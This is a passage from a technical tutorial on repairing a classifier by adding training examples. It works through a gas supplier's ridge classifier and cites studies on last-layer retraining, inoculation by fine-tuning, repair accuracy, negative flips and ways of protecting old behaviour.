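Take the ridge classifier with tone on a scale of 3, so that a polite gas leak report has x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −3, and set the penalty λ to 10. The supplier adds polite danger reports labelled "urgent" to the 50 original messages and retrains after each one:

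| Polite danger reports added | w₁ (danger) | w₂ (tone) | Score of the polite gas leak | Score of an angry danger report | Score of a furious complaint about a bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.29 | −0.78 | 0.98 | +0.78 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.21 | −0.30 | 0.96 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.95 | +0.02 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.13 | +0.16 | 0.94 | −0.16 |

The classifier at first confidently misclassifies the gas leak message. Adding two examples to the training data moves the message's score almost exactly to the threshold, and adding a third puts it in the right class. The same three additions lower the score of an angry danger report by only 0.04.

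Three polite reports are enough to change the gas leak's class, but its score is then only +0.16, and a slight change of wording could push it back below 0. With n polite reports in the training set, the score is (1900n − 4000)/(1900n + 5100). It reaches +0.5 with seven reports and +0.8 with 22.

The classifier now also labels the furious complaint correctly, although the supplier added no messages like it. In this classifier, the complaint and a polite danger report have opposite values on both features, so their scores are always opposite. If the classifier also has an unpenalized constant, adding three reports brings the gas leak's score to +0.18 but the complaint's only to −0.08.

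The number of examples the repair needs depends heavily on the penalty. With λ = 1, adding a single polite report moves the gas leak's score from −0.80 to +0.61. The penalty is the main reason the weight stays on tone, so the repair needs fewer examples when the penalty is weaker.

For the same reason, the number of original messages hardly matters. With 5,000 of them instead of 50 and λ still at 10, three polite reports bring the gas leak message's score to +0.13. But some software averages the squared errors instead of adding them, which in effect makes the penalty grow with the training set. The same repair would then take about 220 polite reports, unless the supplier gives each one more weight.

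### The update formula

Let X be the table of training features, with one row per message, and t the list of their labels as +1 or −1. Ridge regression finds the weights w that solve

Aw = X't, where A = X'X + λI

Here X' is X with rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix. The score of a message x is f(x) = x'w. Adding a message z with label y adds zz' to A and yz to the right-hand side. If w⁺ denotes the new weights and f⁺ the new scores, subtracting the old equation from the new one leaves

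w⁺ − w = (y − f⁺(z)) · A⁻¹z

This still contains the new score of z. Multiplying both sides by z' and rearranging gives y − f⁺(z) = (y − f(z))/(1 + z'A⁻¹z), so retraining divides the error on the added message by 1 + z'A⁻¹z. The score of any message x therefore changes by

(y − f(z)) · x'A⁻¹z / (1 + z'A⁻¹z)

For the first polite report, the old score is −0.784 and the label is +1, so the error y − f(z) is 1.784. With λ = 10, z'A⁻¹z is 0.3725. The change at z is 1.784 · 0.3725/1.3725 = 0.484, which takes the score from −0.784 to −0.300, as in the table. For an angry danger report, x'A⁻¹z is −0.0157, so the change is −0.02.

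The first factor, y − f(z), is the classifier's error on the new message. Adding an example that the classifier already scores at its target changes nothing, which is one reason to choose examples from known failures.

The term x'A⁻¹z determines how far the repair spreads. In the 50 original messages, danger and anger always rise and fall together, so the messages all lie on one line through the origin. Along this line, the original data and the penalty together contribute 510 to A. At right angles to it, the penalty alone contributes 10. Because the formula uses the inverse of A, a shared component at right angles to the line counts 51 times as much as one of the same size along it. An angry danger report lies on the line, so its score barely moves. A repair spreads furthest to inputs that resemble the new example in directions the original data barely covered.

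### A repair that stays with one message

The same formula explains how a repair can work on the added example and fail on others like it. Suppose the first polite report contains ten words that appear in none of the original messages, such as the names of a street and a dog. Each word is a feature with the value 1 if it is present and 0 if not. These are the scores after retraining with λ = 10:

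| Message | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The added polite danger report | −0.78 | +0.25 |
| Another polite danger report, without the ten words | −0.78 | −0.50 |
| A polite billing question that contains the ten words | −0.98 | −0.22 |

The added report is now in the right class, but another customer's report is still clearly misclassified. If the added report had not contained the ten words, training on it would have brought both reports to −0.30. Instead, much of the change went to those words, which no other training message ties to either label. As a result, a billing question from the same street and dog owner has lost most of its margin. Contrast pairs reduce this risk, and testing on messages by other writers shows whether the problem has occurred.

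Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, tested how far a repair spreads in an artificial search problem. Their model was a Gaussian process, a kernel model whose predictions follow an update formula of the same form. After 332 observations in a five-dimensional space, it ranked a broad, fairly good region A above a narrow, better region B. The researchers analysed 19 runs with this error and added accurate observations to each:

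| Observations added | Runs corrected by random observations | Runs corrected by observations near B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| 2 | 0 of 19 | 16 of 19 |
| 5 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| 10 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 |

Adding observations near B corrected the model's ranking without a matching reduction in its error over the whole space. In one run, the ranking changed with one added observation, changed back with two, and settled on the right answer with five, so a single successful retraining can be a borderline result. The researchers knew where B was, much as the supplier knows after its audit that the classifier fails on polite reports of danger.

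### Approximating the effect, and deleting old examples

Logistic regression and neural networks have no exact formula of this kind, but influence functions approximate one. *Pair the Dots* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2020) uses them to trace errors back to training examples. One of its film-review classifiers misclassified a sentence saying that the best way to enjoy a film was to lower one's expectations, because its output depended too much on the word "best". The method linked this to training reviews that used the word as praise.

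Influence functions estimate the change in the weights as the inverse of the Hessian (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives) times the gradient of the loss on the new example. For ridge regression, this gives the formula above without the division by 1 + z'A⁻¹z. The estimated rise for the first polite report is then 0.66 instead of 0.48 at λ = 10, and 6.5 instead of 1.4 at λ = 1. Influence functions are therefore least accurate for an example that fills a large gap, although they may still rank candidate examples usefully.

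An alternative to adding examples is to remove the old ones that caused the failure. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (Tanno, Pradier and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that identifies harmful training examples and erases their effect from the network. The method suits training sets that contain wrong labels or corrupted inputs. But the gas supplier's 50 labels are all correct, and each message contributes equally to the error. With λ = 10, deleting 49 of the messages would still leave the polite gas leak at −0.40, because deleting examples cannot add the missing combination.

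### When training changes the features too

The update formula also describes a linear layer on a frozen encoder, if x and z stand for the encoder's features and training minimises squared error. Fine-tuning the encoder changes those features too. A small training step on z then changes the score at x depending on how strongly the same weights throughout the network affect both scores. Two messages with little in common in the final layer may still share many earlier computations, so a repair can affect more messages than it would with a frozen encoder, which can help or harm.

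Leaving out the old data, which some builders do to save time, changes the classifier in another way. The original messages keep nearly the same scores because the matrix A contains all of them. If the supplier starts with its trained ridge classifier and takes gradient steps on the polite gas leak alone, the weights move in the direction of z, and angry danger reports lose 0.8 points for every point the gas leak gains. They reach the threshold when the gas leak scores +0.44. When it scores +1, they score −0.45 and are in the wrong class.

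Fine-tuning on a mix of old and new examples can correct a classifier's errors without lowering its accuracy on ordinary data. *Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021) generated images that a classifier got wrong, grouped similar ones and asked a person to label each group. It then fine-tuned the classifier on the sum of two losses, one for the original training data and one for the labelled failures, with a weight that sets how much the failures count. This corrected errors such as reading some 50 km/h signs as 80 km/h. For a classifier of handwritten digits, accuracy on the ordinary test set rose from 98.3% to 99.1% after the repair.

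### Retraining the last layer or everything

A builder with a fine-tuned network can retrain only its final layer on the new data. This takes little computation and leaves the features unchanged. Retraining that layer is enough if the network already represents the right feature but gives it too little weight.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that this is often the case. One of their tasks, Waterbirds, is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually matches the bird. The largest of the four combinations of bird and background has 3,498 training pictures and the smallest has 56. The researchers trained networks normally, then replaced the last layer with one trained on a small set containing equal numbers of each combination:

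| Task | Worst combination, before | Worst combination, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

On every task, accuracy rose on the worst feature combination but fell on average. The average weights each combination by its frequency in the training data, where the shortcut usually gives the right answer. A supplier that tests a classifier only on its ordinary mail might therefore conclude that such a repair had made it worse.

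A network can learn the right feature even with no training pictures of the rare combinations. One bird classifier trained without such pictures got only 38.4% right on its worst combination, but 94% when the researchers replaced the background with plain grey. It could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

Training a new last layer doesn't always work when the correlation in the original data is perfect. Kirichenko and colleagues also built pictures with a simple digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit always agreed with the label in training, a new last layer could not reliably tell cars from trucks, but it could when they agreed 99% of the time. Danger and tone are perfectly correlated in the gas supplier's 50 original messages, so an encoder fine-tuned on them may have weakened features for danger. It is safer to return to the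 original pretrained encoder and train a new last layer on all the messages.

Last-layer retraining is also insufficient when the repair depends on features that the network represents poorly. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an image classifier rely more on shape and less on texture by using pictures with altered textures. On images where the two conflict, the original network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer raised this to 34.0%, while a network trained entirely on the altered pictures reached 81.4%. Both changes lowered accuracy on ordinary photos, from 76.0% to 65.1% with the new last layer and to 60.3% with full training.

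The gains in the table come mostly from the balanced data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) separately varied the balance of combinations in the first training set and in the set used to retrain the last layer, then compared the result with a network trained in one stage on the same total amount of data. Retraining the last layer helped substantially only when its data was better balanced than the first set. When the balance was equal, the two methods had similar accuracy on the worst combination. Retraining the last layer on new messages that follow the mailbox's existing pattern will therefore leave the classifier's errors in place.

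However, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that on medical data, retraining only the last layer can improve results on the worst combination but remains susceptible to shortcuts. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that no single layer of the image networks it examined contains the shortcut, and that the layers that contribute most depend on the dataset and the architecture. It recommends choosing which layers to retrain case by case.

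Tanno and colleagues warn that a network retrained from scratch may differ drastically from the original and lose properties that the builder wanted to keep. It is therefore sensible for the supplier to train a new last layer first and test the classifier on the held-out polite danger reports. If it still fails, the supplier can fine-tune the whole encoder on the old and new messages together.

### A repair checked on every input

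Most studies measure a repair on a sample, which can miss rare failures. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) could test every input in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* because their tasks were small and artificial. Their models are Transformer Programs, neural networks restricted so that they can be converted into readable Python code after training.

In the histogram task, the model replaces each value in a list with the number of times it occurs, so [1, 5, 1, 2] becomes [2, 1, 2, 1]. One trained program got every list in its test sample right. But when given a list of seven 4s, it answered "six" at every position. Its code counted to seven correctly but could not output "seven", because its possible answers came from the training labels and none of them was "seven".

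Lee and colleagues then tested another model, with the same design but a different random seed, on all 335,922 lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. It failed on 42 lists: all six in which one value occurs seven times, and 36 of the 216 in which the highest count is six. The missing label cannot explain the second group, because "six" was available as an answer. Random testing can easily miss such failures, because a sample of 2,000 lists would contain none of the 42 about 78% of the time.

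To repair the model, the researchers built 45% of the training examples to contain high counts. In 60% of these, all values were identical, and in the rest, one value filled at least half the list. They retrained the whole model with five random seeds, and all five copies got all 335,922 lists right. This shows that the repair worked for lists of up to seven values, but not whether it works for longer ones.

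### When the diagnosis is not enough

The same approach had less success with frequency ranking, where the model must list the distinct values from most to least frequent and break ties by which value came first. The correct answer for [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4] is [4, 3, 1], but the original program returned [4, 4, 1]. Many errors involved ties, so Lee and colleagues aimed for 40% of the new training examples to have at least three values tied for the highest count. The new program was still wrong on this input, returning [4, 1, 1].

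The code shows that both programs went wrong on this list because of the weights that turn a count into an answer. To choose the second value, a program adds up contributions to the score of each possible answer. The old program correctly counted four 4s, but this count lowered the score of the right answer, 3, by 8.58 and the score of 4 by only 1.45, so it chose 4. The new program correctly counted two 3s, but this count lowered the score of 3 by 8.13 and raised the score of 1 by 2.14, so it chose 1. More examples had changed the error without removing its cause.

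The share of lists with a completely correct answer rose from 16.45% to 57.60%, but this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the ties because the researchers also requested five times as many training examples, used a slightly larger model and a different random seed, and tested on a set with more ties. In a separate comparison, more data alone did not help. The average share of correct positions fell from 81.8% to 69.2% when the researchers requested 50,000 ordinary examples instead of 20,000.

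Sorting shows a further problem. An early program turned six 3s into a 1 and five 3s, so Lee and colleagues again added examples with high counts. They tested each recipe with five seeds on all 19,530 possible lists of one to six values drawn from five symbols:

| Training examples | Failing lists for each of five seeds | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13, 9, 4, 9, 20 | 11.0 |
| 45% with high counts | 76, 47, 33, 34, 49 | 47.8 |
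| 15% with high counts | 262, 85, 62, 31, 67 | 101.4 |
| 30% with high counts | 579, 128, 397, 29, 16 | 229.8 |
| 30% resembling the remaining failures | 13, 15, 51, 22, 67 | 33.6 |
| Varied ordinary lists kept, 30% difficult lists | 68, 1, 4, 0, 2 | 15.0 |
| Varied ordinary lists kept, 50% difficult lists | 1, 22, 5, 14, 16 | 11.6 |

The 45% recipe fixed all five lists of six identical values for every seed, but it more than quadrupled the average number of failures. Testing only the target lists would have missed this increase. The other two recipes with high counts increased the average even more.

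The researchers' analysis suggested that repeated difficult examples had displaced distinct ordinary ones. They removed duplicates from the ordinary examples and kept the remaining ones as a base. With 30% difficult lists, one of the five copies then sorted every list correctly and three others failed on at most four. But the fifth failed on 68, so the average was worse than with ordinary training. The perfect copy came from about 30 exploratory retraining runs, so the study does not establish a reliable way to repair sorting.

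The gas supplier should add polite danger reports without dropping varied messages to make room for them. If the training set's size is fixed, it should remove duplicates first. It should also train several copies of the classifier and check for negative flips, which are inputs that the old classifier got right and the new one gets wrong.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A small amount of added data can also help to diagnose a failure. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed this at a time when researchers were publishing many "challenge datasets" on which language classifiers did badly. A low score did not reveal whether the model was incapable of the task or had simply never seen such examples. They therefore continued training the model on a small number of challenge examples, then measured it again on both the original test and the challenge test. There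 are three main outcomes:

| Outcome | Challenge test | Original test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gap closes | Accuracy holds | The original training data lacked variety |
| 2 | The failure persists | Accuracy holds | The model cannot learn to handle these inputs from a few examples |
| 3 | It may improve or not | Accuracy falls | The two datasets conflict, or one contains patterns that the other lacks |

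All three outcomes occurred in their experiments. In one challenge, the second sentence of each pair ended in "and false is not true", which contains a negation but doesn't change the sentence's meaning. After training on 100 such examples, equivalent to less than 0.03% of its original training data, one network closed more than 90% of the gap and kept its accuracy on ordinary pairs. If the gas supplier's classifier responded the same way, labelling more polite danger reports would be the right repair.

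Spelling errors led to the second outcome. Accuracy on misspelled sentences hardly improved, even in a version of the network that also processed individual characters. When this happens, more examples of the same kind are of little use, and the builder should consider different features or a different model. A linear classifier with one feature per word can also show the third outcome on the product review "not good", because raising its accuracy on that phrase damages its scores for other phrases.

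The third outcome occurred on questions about numbers, where 100 examples closed the gap for one network and 750 did so for another. Both networks became substantially less accurate on ordinary sentences. They had probably not learned arithmetic, since three simple rules were enough to label more than 80% of these examples correctly. For instance, 35% of the examples had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those had the same label.

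Liu and colleagues add that a builder learns little from the method when nearly all the challenge examples have the same label, since the model can learn to give that label to everything. A batch consisting only of polite danger reports has this problem, which a batch of contrast pairs avoids.

The third outcome can also result from the training procedure. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on the challenge examples alone, although they used original data to decide when to stop. The ridge calculation shows that training only on a polite gas leak report can ruin the scores of angry ones, even though one set of weights fits both. Repeating the test with the old examples mixed in, as Slack and colleagues do, would help show whether the old and new data conflict.

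Later studies found the third outcome on other tasks. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), fine-tuning RoBERTa on 100 to 300 altered examples made it better at judging altered statements about tables but lowered its accuracy on the original tests. The paper concludes that the task needs better models or training methods. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) extends the method to question answering and takes up the concern that fine-tuning fits the model to quirks of the challenge set. Liu and colleagues had suspected this in a set where every distracting sentence came at the end of its paragraph.

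Zhang and colleagues add a control that the original method lacked. They taught an image classifier a shortcut by putting a small mark on every car in its training data. Adding the mark to pictures of other objects then changed 33.5% of its answers, compared with 1.2% before it learned the shortcut. For the repair they added pictures of other objects with the mark and of cars without it, all correctly labelled. The control used exactly the same pictures with no marks at all. Both versions also trained on a further 5,000 pictures in each pass:

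| Pictures added | Fall in changed answers, marked pictures | Fall in changed answers, same pictures without marks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.7 points | 8.8 points |
| 50 | 23.4 points | 8.7 points |
| 200 | 27.7 points | 7.8 points |

With 50 pictures, accuracy on cars rose from 48.3% to 80.5%, but the mark still changed about 10% of answers. More than a third of the fall in changed answers also occurred in the control, so that part did not depend on breaking the link between the mark and the label. The supplier can run a similar control by training one copy with its new contrast pairs and another with equally many ordinary messages from the mailbox. Only the difference between the two copies' results on held-out polite danger reports measures what the choice of examples contributed.

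## Checking a repaired classifier

Repair accuracy is a retrained classifier's accuracy on held-out inputs that the old classifier got wrong. The old classifier scores 0% on these inputs by definition, so almost any change looks like an improvement. With two classes, for example, a classifier that always gives the opposite answer to the old one has a repair accuracy of 100%, but it misclassifies every input the old one got right.

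The gas supplier therefore needs more than one test:

| Test | At the gas supplier | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out inputs from the repaired combination | Polite danger reports by people who wrote none of the training messages | The repair works only on the added messages |
| Nearby combinations that the new examples did not target | Apologetic billing questions, furious complaints about a bill, polite messages about a danger that is over | The new examples created another shortcut |
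| An ordinary sample, drawn without regard to failure | 1,000 random messages from recent mail | The classifier now gets wrong what it used to get right |
| A baseline that sees only superficial cues | A classifier trained and tested on messages with every mention of a danger or a bill blanked out | A classifier can pass the test without the right feature |

The ordinary sample cannot replace the first two tests. If the supplier receives 2,000 messages a month and 10 of them are polite danger reports, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about five, which is too few to measure how well the classifier handles them.

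The baseline classifies messages with the danger and the bill blanked out, to check that the two messages in each contrast pair differ in nothing else. In a good pair, the blanked messages are identical, so the baseline gives them the same class and never gets both right. If it gets many pairs right, something else in the messages, such as their length or a stock opening, reveals the label.

One retrained copy may pass these checks by luck, so the supplier should test about five copies. Copies of a linear model trained on the same data with different seeds are identical, so the supplier can instead train each copy on a different random sample of the old and new messages.

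### Repairing a vision-language model

Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, applied such tests to a model with 8 billion parameters that answers questions about images. The model is much larger than a small classifier, but its task had only two classes because every answer was yes or no. Each pair of questions was about the same image and had opposite answers, such as "Is there a white drape in the image?" and "Is there a purple drape in the image?". A pair counted as correct only if the model got both right. The pairs covered whether an object is present, its colour, its position relative to another object, the number of objects, and negated statements.

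The researchers generated 2.5 million pairs from existing image annotations, and the model failed on 22.2% of them. They trained it on 12,000 failures from this and an earlier, smaller round, after checking the labels, together with 12,000 general examples. They then tested it on 1,500 other failures and on 747 ordinary pairs, drawn whether or not the model failed on them. One of the researchers labelled the ordinary pairs without seeing the stored labels or any model's answers. These are averages over five training runs:

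| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out failures | 10.0% | 82.8% |
| Held-out failures, negation only | 15.3% | 88.9% |
| Ordinary pairs | 87.4% | 92.4% |
| Ordinary pairs, position only | 66.7% | 96.8% |
| Ordinary pairs, negation only | 88.7% | 79.7% |

The first row starts at 10.0% instead of 0%, probably because the test used a slightly different instruction from the search for failures.

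The repair succeeded overall, fixing 73.8% of the model's errors on ordinary pairs and breaking 4.9% of its correct answers. But it made the model worse at negation, even though the results on held-out negation failures suggested a large improvement.

### Why negation got worse

The right answer to "Is there no car in the image?" is "no" if the image contains a car and "yes" if it does not. Only 146 (6.1%) of the 2,400 negation pairs in the training set were about absent objects, so the model could do well in training by answering "no" to negated questions. This rule also gave a high repair accuracy, because only 19 of the 300 held-out failures were about absent objects. In the ordinary test, half of the negation pairs were about absent objects. Accuracy on these fell from 88.0% to 65.9%, while accuracy on the other half rose from 89.3% to 93.6%.

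A comparison model supports this explanation, because it too lost the most accuracy on a kind of question that was rare in its training data. Qi and Wang trained it on 12,000 pairs drawn regardless of failure. Of its 2,400 negation pairs, 23.4% were about whether an absent object was present, and on questions of that kind it kept the original accuracy of 96.0%, while the repaired model from the same seed fell to 72.0%. Only 8 of the negation pairs were about the position of an absent object, and on such questions the comparison model's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 16.0%.

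The comparison model had a repair accuracy of only 73.4%, but it got 92.0% of the ordinary pairs right, almost as many as the repaired model. Choosing failures therefore raised accuracy on other failures but hardly helped on ordinary pairs. A batch made only of failures has a gap of its own, because it leaves out whatever the old classifier did well on. Under the update formula, a message that already scores at its target doesn't change the weights on its own, but including it in a batch helps keep its score there while the other new messages change the weights.

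### What the wording gave away

Qi and Wang also trained a baseline on the text of the questions alone, without the images. It got both answers right on 73.2% of the held-out failures, less than 10 points behind the repaired model. On negation it scored 93.7% on the failures but only 50.0% on the ordinary pairs, so the clue in the wording was specific to the failures.

The counting questions had a simpler clue in their grammar. The question generator wrote "Is there exactly one toilet" in the singular and "Are there exactly six toilets" in the plural. Answering "yes" to singular questions and "no" to plural ones correctly answers 78.7% of the held-out counting failures.

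The baseline also helps to locate real improvements. It got 244 of the ordinary pairs wrong, so their wording points to the wrong answer. On these pairs the repaired model scored 82.4% and the original 84.8%, a difference within the margin of error. For questions about position, however, accuracy on such pairs rose from 70.8% to 97.5%, so this part of the repair must use the image. The supplier can split its own results the same way by counting separately the messages that the blanked-out baseline gets wrong.

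### Wrong labels among the failures

A list of failures contains a far higher proportion of wrong labels than the data it comes from. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of 1,000 messages, and 50 of the messages have wrong labels, unrelated to the classifier's errors. It makes 95 real errors on the 950 correctly labelled messages. It also gives the right answer to 45 of the 50 mislabelled messages, which are counted as failures because the answers don't match the labels. Of the 140 apparent failures, 45 (32%) are therefore label errors, although only 5% of all labels are wrong. Even a perfect classifier would have a repair accuracy of 68% when tested on those 140 messages with their existing labels.

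Qi and Wang found a similar share when they audited 100 of the model's apparent failures. Of these, 45 were model errors, 37 had a wrong label and 18 were ambiguous. They therefore had three other AI models answer each question without seeing its label, and kept a pair only if the majority agreed with both labels. On the audited failures, this check let through 1 of the 37 wrong labels, but it also discarded 15 of the 45 model errors. They used the same 100 failures to set up the check, so it may do somewhat worse on others.

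Training on unchecked failures gave a respectable-looking repair accuracy of 76.0%, but accuracy on ordinary pairs was 80.8%, down from 87.4% before any repair. The model got only 4.0% of the negation pairs about absent objects right. The problem showed up on the ordinary pairs and in a test that replaced each photo with a black image. It did not show up on four public benchmarks that the researchers had used during development, where the model scored within 0.7 points of the properly repaired one.

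Checking the labels of failures takes little work by comparison. The supplier can have two people relabel every message on its list, as it does for newly written messages, before it trains or tests on any of them.

### New wording and other tasks

The ordinary pairs came from the same question generator as the training data, so Qi and Wang also tested the repaired model with reworded questions about position. The rewording lowered its accuracy on ordinary pairs from 96.8% to 87.3%, still far above the original model's 62.0% on the reworded questions.

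The repaired model did worse on a new set of photos, which showed one object on, under or beside another. It had to answer one true and one false question about each photo. For objects under others, it got both right on 26.4% of the photos, down from 84.5% before the repair. It usually agreed both that the object was "under" the table and that it was "on" the table. When the researchers asked about the same photos using "below" and "above", it got 99.6% right. The repair questions had used those two words but never "under". At the gas supplier, a classifier repaired with messages about a "smell of gas" may still misclassify "a funny whiff near the cooker", so the held-out reports should use words that the new training messages do not.

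The training also worsened performance on a task it did not include. Given two images and a caption, the original model described both images before choosing one. It chose correctly for both of two opposite captions in 74.3% of cases. After the repair, it usually answered with a single word, and this figure fell to 49.6%. Training on the general examples alone lowered it to 48.4%, so the repair examples were not needed to cause the drop.

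The attempt to restore this ability shows why testing one trained copy is not enough. The researchers replaced some of the general examples with two-image ones. In the first run, accuracy rose to 76.0%, slightly above the original level, which on its own would have suggested a full recovery. In four more runs with other seeds, it reached only 55.9% to 60.8%.

### Negative flips

An accuracy figure doesn't show how many individual answers changed. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by only the inputs that the old model got right, which gives a higher rate. If the old classifier gets 900 of 1,000 messages right and the new one gets 18 of those wrong, the rate is 1.8% by the first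 definition and 2.0% by the second. The later paper found no single signal that predicts which of a language model's answers an update will break. A builder therefore has to run both versions on the same inputs and compare their answers.

Suppose that the supplier does this with 1,000 ordinary messages. The retrained classifier fixes 30 errors and breaks 18 correct answers, so accuracy rises by 1.2 points. The other 952 messages do not help to decide which classifier is better, because both are right or both are wrong. If the two were equally good, each of the 48 changes would be as likely to be a break as a fix. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

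(fixed − broken)² / (fixed + broken) = (30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 144/48 = 3.0

If two classifiers are equally good, this statistic exceeds 3.84 5% of the time. The supplier's 3.0 is below that, so the rise could be chance. At the same rates of fixing and breaking, the expected result would reach 3.84 with about 1,300 messages, but about half of such tests would still fall below 3.84. If the same gain of 1.2 points came from 12 fixes and no breaks, the statistic would be 144/12 = 12, which is strong evidence of a real improvement.

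McNemar's test counts all changes equally, even though some errors cost the supplier more than others. Suppose a false alarm costs 10 and a missed emergency costs 100. If the 30 fixed errors were all false alarms, and the 18 new errors are 15 false alarms and 3 missed emergencies, the repair saves 300 but adds 450 in new costs. The repaired classifier is then more accurate but costs the supplier 150 more.

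### How much retraining shuffles

Retraining breaks correct answers even when the new examples are perfectly ordinary. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, measured this with RoBERTa on training sets about as small as those in this field usually are. They fine-tuned the encoder on an old training set, then fine-tuned it afresh on the old and new examples together. The results are averages over ten seeds, and the last column follows from the other figures:

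| Task | Old + new examples | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Broken | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to a voice assistant | 1,000 + 500 | 81.8% | 83.4% | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| Questions to a bank | 700 + 300 | 82.8% | 86.2% | 3.0% | 6.4% |
| News topics | 120 + 180 | 85.0% | 88.0% | 3.4% | 6.4% |

The news classifier made about one new error for every two it fixed. The table also gives a baseline for repair accuracy, since nobody targeted any failure in these experiments. The news classifier got 15% of inputs wrong at first and fixed 6.4% of all inputs, a repair accuracy of 43%. Repair accuracy on the other two tasks was 27% and 37%.

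Retraining a classifier to fix a specific failure can still break answers that were correct. In *NEURECOVER*, Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022) retrained image networks to correct one frequent confusion, such as labelling cats as dogs. Depending on the network and dataset, retraining fixed 9% to 36% of the errors on the target class and broke 2.3% to 12.7% of all previously correct answers. Fixes and breaks often occurred within the same class.

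Some of these flips are not caused by the new examples. Two of the BERT copies that McCoy and colleagues trained on identical data disagreed on 6.9% of ordinary sentence pairs, so replacing one copy with another equally accurate one could turn up to about 3.4% of the answers from right to wrong. The supplier can measure this share by retraining a few copies on only the old messages, with new seeds, and counting their negative flips. If the repaired copies have no more negative flips than these controls, the new examples are probably not the cause, and the supplier should look for a more stable way of training.

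### Protecting old behaviour

The simplest protection is replay, which means mixing old examples into the new training data. For a classifier with a few thousand examples, this requires little more than keeping the old file. Qi and Wang labelled the general examples mostly with the model's own earlier answers, which keeps the new model's behaviour close to the old one's. Replay doubled the number of training steps. Without it, repair accuracy was slightly higher, at 84.1%, and so was accuracy on ordinary pairs. But on a separate test of whether objects are present, the share of "yes" answers rose from 44.1% to 65.2%, and the F1 score fell from 93.2% to 78.6%. Replay protects only the abilities its examples cover, as the two-image task showed.

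Starting from the old weights helps too. When Schumann and colleagues continued training the old classifier on all the data instead of returning to the original encoder, the share of broken answers fell to 2.8%, 1.6% and 2.4% on the three tasks. They then averaged the old and new weights:

weights = α · old + (1 − α) · new

With α chosen on validation data, this reduced the share to 1.4%, 0.8% and 1.5%, and accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary retraining. The builder can adjust α without retraining. Averaging 16 retrained copies before mixing in the old weights lowered the share further, to between 0.6% and 0.9%, but took 16 times as much training. The method requires a new classifier that started from the old one, because mixing two separately trained networks gave poor accuracy.

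A large α weakens a repair because the old weights contain the error. In the ridge example with three added reports, the polite gas leak scores −0.78 with the old weights and +0.16 with the new ones, so the weighted average is above 0 only if α is less than 0.17. With 22 added reports, the new score is +0.8 and α can be as high as 0.5. The supplier should therefore choose α using the held-out danger reports as well as ordinary mail.

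Other methods protect the margins of old answers during training. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, studied image classifiers that have to learn additional classes. During training, the researchers add a constant to the scores of the new classes, which forces the network to separate the old classes more clearly, and they remove it afterwards. They also penalise differences from the outputs of two reference models, the old model and a model trained normally on all the classes, especially where the reference model is right. On a dataset of 100 classes, negative flips fell from 14.0% to 9.3%, or from 7.1% to 3.3% when only the last layer of a pretrained network was trained. The method requires training an extra model and tuning the constant for each dataset. The gas supplier has no new class, so it could use the penalty alone,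 applied to old messages that the old classifier got right.

Regression-controlled repair changes as few weights as possible. The method of Tokui and colleagues compares the network with a version saved one pass earlier in training. It looks for weights that changed a lot and that strongly affect inputs the network has since got wrong, but not inputs it has since got right. It then searches for better values for only those weights. On the targeted confusions, it broke 0.2% to 2.0% of correct answers but fixed only 2% to 12% of the errors on the target class. That may suit a system where people must investigate every new error, but it would leave most errors on polite danger reports unfixed.

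None of these methods guarantees anything about the old behaviour. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, offer a guarantee by computing a range for each weight, such that any network with all its weights inside the ranges stays above a chosen accuracy on the old task. Training may then use any new data, as long as it moves weights that leave their range back to the edge. Because the calculation relies on a finite sample, the accuracy on that sample has to exceed the chosen floor by

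√(ln(1/β) / (2N))

where N is the number of test inputs and β the accepted risk of being wrong. For 1,000 messages and a risk of 5%, this is 3.9 points, so guaranteeing 90% takes a measured 93.9%. In deep networks the ranges for the early layers can become so narrow that those layers hardly change. The guarantee also covers only average accuracy, so individual answers can still flip, and the permitted ranges may not contain a classifier that handles the polite gas leak.

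### Accepting, extending or reversing the repair

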